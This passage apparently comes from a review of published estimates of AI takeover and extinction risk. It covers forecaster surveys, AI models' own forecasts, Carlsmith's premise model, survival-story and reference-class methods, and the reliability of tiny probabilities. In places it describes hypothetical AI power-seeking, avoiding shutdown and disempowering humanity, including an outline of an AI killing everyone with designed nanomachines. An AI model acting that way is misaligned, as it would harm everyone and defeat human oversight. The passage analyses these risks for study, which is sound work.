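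Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Nor did the sceptics doubt that AI would become powerful. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of the fields that matter to the economy. The concerned group gave 88%. The Institute found that the two groups disagreed mainly about:

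1. how long it will take AIs to go far beyond humans in every relevant field
2. how often AIs will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
3. whether killing everyone would still be difficult for an advanced AI
4. how well society will respond to the danger

The difficulty of killing everyone is closely related to the dispute about physical control. But the list doesn't include specialisation, the leader's advantage or the behaviour of rival AIs, which are central to whether one agent could win. These matter much less to someone forecasting a catastrophe that many AIs could cause together.

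The two groups' specific disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought a sudden extinction was unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that cleverer species have often wiped out less clever ones after arriving somewhere new, as when large mammals died out after humans reached new continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

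One commenter on the Institute's post suggested that people who expect a break with history rely more on theory because they have to explain why it would happen, while people who expect history to continue can point to the record. Another commenter accepted this, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one had failed to move a group of good forecasters even to 1–2%. That is a fair reason to lower a 20% estimate, but a weaker reason to accept 0.12%, because the sceptics were also assuming that the pace of change would stay much as it had been.

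The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer would worry the sceptics if it was yes and reassure the concerned group if it was no. The Institute expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the two groups.

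Most other questions that mattered to one group mattered much less to the other. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics looked for evidence of lethal new technologies or of an AI actually seeking power. Both groups would also change their estimates a lot if their own peers did, which suggests that some of the disagreement is social.

The gap was much smaller over a longer period. The sceptics gave a median estimate of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, for the chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics spread this risk over the centuries, whereas the concerned group expected much of it before 2100.

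The Institute also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future. This question is much closer to disempowerment than the one about catastrophe. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The typical concerned participant thought displacement by 2045 about as likely as not, but gave only a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. That participant must therefore see a good chance that AIs will run the world and people will survive. The sceptics also thought displacement would probably come, but about four centuries later. Displacement would not require a single AI to be in charge, though, and people might hand over control willingly.

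*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found similar causes of disagreement. It used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists rarely disagreed about what is true now. On existential risk and jobs, they differed mainly in their forecasts and in what they thought would cause what.

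The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. LeCun argues that breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage, and that people's own AI assistants will block manipulative AIs much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compares controlling a superintelligence permanently to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure. Of these arguments, only LeCun's first, which is close to Hanson's argument about small innovations, bears directly on whether a single AI could take power.

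### The expert panel of 2026

The 2022 and 2023 forecasts are out of date, since most participants made them before GPT-4's release or within weeks of it. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how likely AI was to directly cause a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

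This definition excludes some of the worst outcomes, such as an AI taking over while killing few people, or the population dwindling slowly over decades. That makes the forecasts easier to check but less useful for estimating the chance of disempowerment.

The estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives experts' median estimates for two scenarios. If progress is slow and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, they put the risk at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, they put it at 1%, 5% and 10% by the same years. The rapid-progress figures are more relevant to anyone who shares the AI Futures Project's view that AI will probably replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

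Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first, which is titotal's argument about warning shots.

The same panel also estimated the chance of a smaller disaster, in which AI causes an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and members of the public 35%. So superforecasters expect AI to do serious harm, but think a harm is very unlikely to grow into a global catastrophe.

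The panel's estimate is also far lower than Hubinger's. He gives a chance of more than 10% that everyone will die in the decade ending in September 2036. The median expert on the panel gives about a 0.8% chance of an AI catastrophe, a much less severe outcome, by the same date, if the panel's risk between 2030 and 2050 is spread evenly.

### Asking the AIs

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts by AI models as well. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) reports that every week each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short justification. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), also from the Institute, gives the results of 10 September, when the four models were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

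The models' median estimate of the probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are two to three times the human experts' estimates. The forecasts imply that the yearly risk will rise steeply. At a constant 0.01% a year, the total risk by the end of 2030 would be about 0.04%, less than a tenth of the models' 0.47%.

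The models' estimates also differed from each other. For 2050, Opus 5's was 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra's was 7.5%. Each model's estimate for 2030 was about 1.4 times as high when it assumed that AI capabilities in six months would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast. The human experts also associate faster progress with more danger.

The Institute also asks the models about "AI-enabled human disempowerment", the closest any of these forecasts comes to takeover. Its launch post includes no figure for this. The phrase could also cover a dictator who used AI to take power from everyone else, so even an exact figure would be at most an upper limit on the chance that AIs take over, and a looser limit on the chance that a single AI does.

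Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, questioned far more models but did not let them search the web. In November, 241 models from 33 developers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median was 10%, and nine-tenths of the models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. The more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13% at the expensive end. The most likely cause was loss of control over AI in 88% of answers and competition between companies or countries in 10%.

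The close agreement among the 241 models is weaker evidence than it seems, because their answers may be closer to one repeated opinion than to 241 independent ones. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including surveys of experts, and 18% of their explanations referred to such surveys or to experts and forecasters.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Kauk took the question word for word from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely they thought future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered, the median was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very large numbers. Answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

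Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* states that the median doubled to 10% in a 2024 survey. That claim needs better evidence, and Kauk, writing in November 2026, still uses the 2023 survey as the benchmark for researchers' opinions.

Several newer surveys asked researchers or officials about something other than the probability of extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Their probability estimates can't be inferred from this policy opinion, since a researcher could want a pause while giving extinction a 1% chance, or oppose one at 20% because rivals wouldn't join in.

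The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts it surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. We can't tell what probability they had in mind without knowing how much risk they would tolerate.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, University College London's Centre for Responsible Innovation describes a survey in which more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?" The team came to a more reassuring conclusion, that the survey suggests researchers aren't concerned about an existential threat. The answers are good evidence of what researchers think of first, but only weak evidence of how likely they think extinction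 is. Someone could give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about disinformation, because it is already happening.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does include probabilities, but for much smaller disasters than an AI takeover. In late 2025, 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms.

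These experts' percentages are more than 30 times as high as the 0.3% that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave for 2030, but the two groups could still agree completely, because they estimated the chances of different events. The panel's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, which is more than 800 times as many people as a million, and $100 billion of damage needn't involve any deaths. The experts considered the centralisation of power one of the five most severe risks, but people could use AI to centralise power, just as AIs might do so themselves.

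### Individual researchers and company leaders

Hubinger gave his estimate in support of Jacob Coxon, also of Anthropic, who had written that no other human activity was as dangerous. Other researchers have given higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50%, without specifying a timeframe. It also reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

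Williams's 70% is conditional, so someone who accepted it but saw a 50% chance that regulation or a slowdown would remove the danger would have an overall estimate of 35%. Alex Turner, another former Google DeepMind researcher, put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). Turner also thought the outcome depended on what people did next, and called for companies to slow down their largest training runs.

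Converted to a constant yearly risk, Hubinger's estimate is about 1%, Turner's is 4% and Williams's is 33%. They work or have worked at the same few companies and know much the same things about AI, so inside information can't be the main reason their estimates differ so much. It might still help explain why their estimates are all so far above those of the Institute's panel.

The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high". The safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic published a warning to his family and friends in November 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) gives a figure of 50% in its headline, but "risk to humanity" could mean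 extinction or something much milder.

The same problem affects the best-known estimate by a company leader. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a 10–25% chance of a "catastrophic outcome". The Forecasting Research Institute cites his 25% as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which is a much stronger claim because extinction is only one kind of catastrophe.

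Axios also gives a p(doom) of around 20% for Elon Musk and 10–20% for Hinton, who told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Both figures are ambiguous in the same way as Duvenaud's 70–80% for "doom", which includes much more than extinction.

Yampolskiy's 99.99% estimate has no deadline, so it doesn't imply that disaster is nearly certain soon. A constant risk of 1% a year would add up to 99.99% after about 920 years. His argument that nobody can guarantee safety forever doesn't show that the yearly risk is large, so on its own it supports a very high estimate only over a very long time.

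LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, calls every such number a wild guess but says AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The 2022 superforecasters, by contrast, gave nuclear war a 0.074% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100, about a fifth of their figure for AI. LeCun may have meant a nuclear war that left survivors, which would make the two views compatible.

Paul Christiano gave no number either, but described an event closer to takeover than most of the others did. He saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (as quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

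The table gathers the numerical estimates. Those from groups of people or models are medians, except for the 272 experts' ratings, which are means.

| Who and when | Event estimated | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts in the same tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | About 3% |
| 11 sceptics, 2023 | Extinction or collapse of civilisation caused by AI | 2100 | 0.12% |
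| 11 concerned experts, 2023 | Extinction or collapse of civilisation caused by AI | 2100 | 20% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No deadline | 5% |
| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or comparable harm | 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
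| Expert panel, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% |
| 241 AI models, November 2026 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No deadline | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
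| Alex Turner, October 2026 | AI kills humanity | Ten years | One in three |
| Marcus Williams, September 2026 | Extinction, if there is no regulation or slowdown | Three years | 70% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Extinction | No deadline | About 50% |
| Neel Nanda | Extinction | No deadline | At least 10% |
| Nikola Jurkovic, November 2026 | "Risk to humanity" | 2030 | 50% |
| Dario Amodei | "Catastrophic outcome", or extinction | Next few decades | 10–25% |
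| Geoffrey Hinton, August 2026 | P(doom), undefined | No deadline | 10–20% |
| Elon Musk | P(doom), undefined | No deadline | About 20% |
| Roman Yampolskiy | P(doom), undefined | No deadline | 99.99% |

### One agent against its rivals

No row in the table gives the probability that a single AI defeats both humanity and its rivals. The AI Impacts question does set an upper limit, since a researcher who gave 5% to extinction or disempowerment must give 5% or less to a lasting takeover by one AI. That number should be lower the more likely the researcher thinks it is that several AIs would share power or that humans would die out some other way.

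The forecasts of deaths don't set an upper limit on the chance of single-agent takeover, because an AI could take all power without killing a tenth of humanity. An expert panel member who gives 0.3% to a catastrophe by 2030 could, without contradiction, either give 1% to single-agent takeover or agree with Grilo that one AI has less than a 0.001% chance of outweighing everyone else.

Kokotajlo's 30% is closer to this report's question, but it is the probability that the leading project or AI gets an opportunity to dominate, which it might not use. Grilo's bound is one of the few estimates that require the winner to overpower the other AIs too, and no one else was asked his question in these surveys or panels.

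## How estimates are calculated from premises and past cases

Most people in these surveys gave a number without showing how they got it. A few writers have published their calculations, so a reader can swap in different figures and see what changes. Some multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to disaster, while others start from how often something similar has happened.

### Carlsmith's six premises

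The best-known calculation is in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the funder Open Philanthropy. It concerns AIs that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. Carlsmith divides the argument that such AIs will cause a disaster by 2070 into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

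| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such AIs at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. AIs that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than AIs that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some AIs in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
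| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

This layout shows which premises an objection affects. For example, Thorstad's doubts about instrumental convergence count against the claims that AIs will seek power, but not against the claim that people can build them. Carlsmith himself questions the incentives to build them, because collections of specialised systems might do the work just as well.

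The step from $1 trillion of damage to the loss of all human power is the most important one for takeover. Carlsmith points out that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so a world that had suffered that much damage might still recover. But he also thinks that a world that had let things get that far would be in serious trouble, and settles on 40%. Keeping his other five figures and changing only this one gives:

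| Chance that the damage grows into disempowerment | Chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13% |
| 40% | 5.1% |
| 90% | 11.6% |

Even complete certainty about this step would raise the result only to 12.8%, the product of the other premises' probabilities. Thorstad's estimate of 0.5% for the same step would cut the result to 0.06%, and a lower estimate would bring it closer to zero.

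In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but he left the six premise figures unchanged. To get above 10% by changing only the disempowerment premise, he would have needed to raise it from 40% to at least 78%. He had already warned that the numbers were unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and the result ranged from about 0.1% with low figures for every premise to about 40% with high ones.

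None of Carlsmith's premises requires one AI to end up with all the power. He adds up the power that all misaligned AIs gain, and says he is less focused than some on scenarios in which one actor dominates the world. To estimate the probability of single-agent takeover from his model, we have to multiply his 5.4% for disempowerment by the chance that one agent ends up with the power. If that chance were 10%, the probability of single-agent takeover by 2070 would be about 0.5%. To stay within Grilo's bound of 0.001% for a decade, that chance would have to be below roughly 1 in 1,100, assuming the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2070.

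### Long chains and vivid stories

Some people think that multiplying the probabilities of many premises makes the risk look too small. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Part of the problem is that people don't like to give very high probabilities. If six steps were each 95% likely, the whole chain would be 74% likely, but a cautious forecaster who put each at 80% would get 26%.

People may also fail to imagine properly that the earlier premises are true. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is hard to control, in which case each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening, and an even chance that it is easy to control, in which case each has a 10% chance. Considered separately, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the true answer is

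½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

because anyone who saw the first few steps happen should conclude that AI is probably hard to control. Carlsmith tries to avoid this error by making every probability conditional, but it's hard to do that well for a world that has already gone badly wrong four times. As a check, he also wrote a version with three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%, though he admits that he was used to his earlier answer by then.

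In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a product of 77%. He thought even that was probably too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. But the fallacy explains very little of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%, since both used the same three premises. Most of the gap comes from the last premise, that misaligned AIs will disempower humanity, which Carlsmith put at 20% and Soares at 95%.

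Soares thinks the main thing an AI needs for a decisive strategic advantage is very good thinking. In his example, an AI that understood proteins well enough could design microscopic machines that spread unnoticed into everyone's blood and then killed everyone at once, and it could hire people over the internet to do the laboratory work. Carlsmith replied that such stories are harder to tell without advanced nanotechnology, biotechnology or almost unlimited hacking. So a large part of the difference between their numbers comes from the dispute about physical control.

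A single chain of premises also leaves out other routes to disaster. If three independent routes each had a 5% chance of causing disaster, the chance that at least one did would be about 14%. Carlsmith therefore treats his own 5% estimate as a minimum, and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI scenarios that don't fit all six premises.

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023) tries to cover all the routes with a single tree of scenarios. It starts with a 26% chance of an AI-related catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070, which it derives from public forecasts on the website Metaculus. The tree branches on how fierce the competition is, how fast AI improves, whether there is one superintelligence or several, and whether AI is misaligned. The final estimates are 5.7% for an existential catastrophe in which people lose control of AI and 6.0%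 for one in which they don't, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that AI made worse.

This is one of the few published models with separate branches for one AI and for many. Multiplying the probabilities along the branches puts about 31% of the catastrophes in worlds with a single, misaligned superintelligence. These catastrophes occur in about 8% of all futures in which AGI arrives by 2070. The 8% isn't much of a guide to the probability that one AI takes over, because a catastrophe in such a world needn't be a takeover and the branch probabilities are guesses. But it does show that a fairly ordinary set of guesses can produce a figure far from Grilo's 0.001%.

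The opposite worry is that a vivid story makes disaster seem too likely. Adding a detail can't make a story more probable, but it often makes the story more convincing. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that, in the following year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the US and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. They asked another group how likely a break in relations was for any reason at all. The first group gave a higher figure than the second.

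Carlsmith has a related doubt about his own argument, which feels to him like "a very specific way things could go". He suspects that such specific pictures of the future are usually wrong, often in ways nobody had discussed. This worry applies more strongly to Soares's scenario of microscopic machines than to Carlsmith's premises, which don't specify how the AIs would win. Using fewer premises doesn't remove the worry, because a single premise can contain several necessary steps.

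### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round and ask how humanity might avoid destruction. They describe four ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AIs exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
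- **Oversight:** some AIs do want to destroy us, but people reliably find them and switch them off.

Each has its own difficulty. A technical plateau would have to come early, because millions of AIs at roughly human level might be dangerous enough. A ban needs the agreement of countries that would each gain by breaking it. AIs may compete with people for resources and resent our attempts to control them. Oversight has to become more reliable as AIs become more powerful.

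Destruction happens only if all four ways of surviving fail, so the calculation multiplies together the chances that each one fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Cappelen and colleagues do this calculation for several imaginary people. The table shows the chance each person gives to each way of surviving.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
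|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to their chances of survival, which differ by less than a factor of three. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's view is unreasonable given the difficulties, and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". To get a risk below 5%, someone who gave the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving us would have to give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance.

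A person who gave each of the four ways a 53% chance, which is not very optimistic, would put the risk at 4.9%. So 5% may be a reasonable guess, but the calculation doesn't show that the risk is at least that high.

Counting ways to survive uses the same mathematics as Carlsmith's method. Both multiply a series of conditional probabilities, so the number of steps affects the answer. Someone who had no idea and answered 50% to every question would get 1.6% from Carlsmith's six premises and 6.25% from the four ways to survive. Adding a fifth way to survive would lower the second figure to about 3.1%.

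The long time frame also raises the estimates. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, over which even a very small yearly risk adds up, so their results are compatible with a low estimate for the next ten years.

These estimates also don't measure takeover. Cappelen and colleagues define destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count a world in which AIs hold political control but leave people largely free in their private lives. A single AI that ruled this way would have taken all power, yet humanity would have survived by their definition. They also consider a world in which misaligned AIs keep one another in check, which is close to what Grilo expects. They think this could save humanity for a time, but that the balance would eventually fail.

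### Starting from past cases

A forecaster can also start from a reference class. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff calculated what each of six reference classes would imply for superhuman AI over 50 years. The table gives his weighted averages.

| Past cases | Chance of human extinction | Share of human resources under AI control |
|---|---|---|
| New species that were more capable than existing ones | 6.7% | 6.0% |
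| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and medicines | 2.3% | – |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Other suggested extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | – |
| Governments and companies | – | 20% |

Depending on how he combined the classes, the chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the expected share of today's human resources under AI control ranged from 5% to 60%. An expected share of 20% could mean that AIs are certain to control a fifth of the resources, or that they have a one-in-five chance of controlling all of them. Either case could involve many AIs rather than one.

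The estimate depends heavily on the choice of class. If AI is like the arrival of a cleverer species, extinction is more than 1,000 times as likely as if AI is like an asteroid. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to new species because the usual arguments about AI concern intelligence and should apply to clever animals too. Grilo's mammal lifespans also come from the history of animals, but they imply a far lower risk.

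Even within one class, the same fact can lead to very different estimates. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans reached their part of the world, which suggests a 50% risk to anyone who thinks AI will be like humans. But humans are only one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. Averaging over all eight gives 6.25%, and averaging over the 450 or so species of primate gives 0.11%. We can't tell from fossils which of these groups an AI would belong to.

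Inventions pose a different problem, since none has ever wiped out humanity. A simple count would put the risk at zero, which is absurdly confident. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical rule that begins as if we had already seen half a disaster and half a non-disaster. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated risk from the next one is

0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

Seven such inventions would give 6.25%, and 80 would give about 0.6%. The estimate depends on how inventions are counted, such as whether all nuclear weapons count as one invention or several.

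Conquests are probably the closest historical precedent for one agent taking power from everyone else, but none of the six classes consists of them. Under the same rule, if 50 rulers had seriously tried to dominate the whole world and all had failed, the estimate for the next attempt would be about 1%. It would take roughly 50,000 failures to lower the estimate to 0.001%. More than 100 billion people have lived and none has ruled the world, so counting each of them as a failure gives about 1 in 200 billion. The same history can therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of about two billion, depending on whether AI is counted as another ruler seeking world domination or as another person.

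Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps answering with the comparison it prefers. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. That seems right, but it makes reference classes more useful for explaining a disagreement than for settling it.

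### Means, medians and very small risks

The result also depends on how the forecaster averages the classes. Freitas-Groff's estimates for the chance of extinction within 50 years average about 4% with the ordinary (arithmetic) mean but only 0.03% with the geometric mean, which one very small number can pull down a long way. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so for 50% and 0.5% it is 5%, while the ordinary mean is about 25%.

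The same thing happens when one person is very unsure how large a risk is. Suppose you think it could be anywhere from 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) to 10⁻¹ (one in ten), and that each tenfold step in between is equally likely to contain the right answer. The median, the value with an even chance of being too high or too low, is halfway along this scale at 10⁻⁴, or 0.01%. But the mean is

(10⁻¹ − 10⁻⁷) ÷ ln(10⁶) ≈ 0.0072

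or about 0.7%, more than 70 times the median. Nine-tenths of it comes from the one-in-six chance that the risk is between 1% and 10%. The risk is probably well below the mean, but the mean is still the right figure for the overall chance of disaster.

If the range extends down to 10⁻⁹, the median falls to 0.001%, the same as Grilo's bound, but the mean falls only to about 0.5%. Someone could therefore think the risk is as likely to be below Grilo's bound as above it, and still have to put the probability of disaster hundreds of times higher than that bound.

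Alex Bates applied this kind of analysis to Carlsmith's model in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Forty-two people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts, answered questions based on Carlsmith's steps. They assumed that AGI would be invented and considered only disasters caused by out-of-control AI. Multiplying their average answers gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. In each one, a computer picked one person's answer to each question at random and multiplied the answers together. About half of the results were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or more. The geometric mean, 1.6%, is Bates's headline estimate.

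A low answer reduces the final estimate, and high answers to other questions can't raise it again. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that result unchanged. Errors in a long chain therefore won't necessarily balance out.

The probability of catastrophe in Bates's simulations is their ordinary mean, around 15%, rather than 1.6%. Similarly, if a coin toss decides whether the risk is 20% or zero, the chance of disaster is 10%, although the geometric mean is zero. The 15% is not far below the 18.7% from multiplying the averages, so taking account of the uncertainty hardly changed the overall chance of disaster. Bates accepts that people could dispute whether 1.6% is a fair betting price, and prefers to say that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, which can be true even if the overall chance of catastrophe is 15%.

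The geometric mean is easier to justify when the numbers are different people's opinions, because it stops one very high estimate from dominating the rest. But each simulated result combines one person's view of alignment with another's view of containment, so it may not be an opinion anyone holds.

Mixing answers in this way also assumes that the steps are unrelated, which Bates recognises as a serious weakness. If people who expect alignment to be hard also expect containment to fail, the simulations will produce too few very high results. The survey shows some sign of this, since respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%, higher than the product of their average answers to the individual steps.

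The survey also supports Carlsmith's emphasis on the step from serious damage to disempowerment. The average probability for this step was 57% among all respondents and 75.9% among self-described experts, a larger gap than for any other step. Changing only this figure to the experts' average raises the product for all respondents from 18.7% to 24.9%.

Another limitation is that Bates's model allows for only one AGI. More AGIs would raise the total risk, though not in proportion to their number if they shared the same flaws. An AGI that wanted all the power would also have to defeat the others.

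## How far the estimates can be trusted

A probability that comes from an argument is only as reliable as the argument, and this matters most when the probability is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report putting a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance of catastrophe if its reasoning is sound. The overall probability also has to cover the case in which the reasoning is flawed:

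P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk is 5%. The total risk is then about 1% × 5%, or 0.05%, which is 500 times the original estimate. In an example from Ord and colleagues, an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, and the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw are each one in 1,000. The total risk is then just over one in a million.

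One in 1,000 isn't an overly pessimistic guess at how often arguments fail. "Probing the Improbable" cites an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal's papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Experts also make mistakes when a lot is at stake. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15, because their model left out the decay of one ingredient, lithium-7.

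The paper's main case is particle colliders. Before the American collider RHIC started up, physicists put the risk that it would create a planet-destroying form of matter below two in a billion a year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. Five years after RHIC started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It used the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but nobody would be around to study a planet that hadn't survived. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion a year, so a flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion.

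Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong barely changes moderate estimates, but it lowers very high ones and raises very low ones. If the argument for Yampolskiy's 99.99% had a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk were 5% in that case, the overall estimate would fall to about 90%.

### Grilo's bound

Grilo can put the probability of single-agent takeover below 0.001% only if the second part of the sum is also below 0.001%. The table shows how narrow a range of values this allows.

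| Chance that his argument is wrong | Highest chance of takeover he can allow if it is |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

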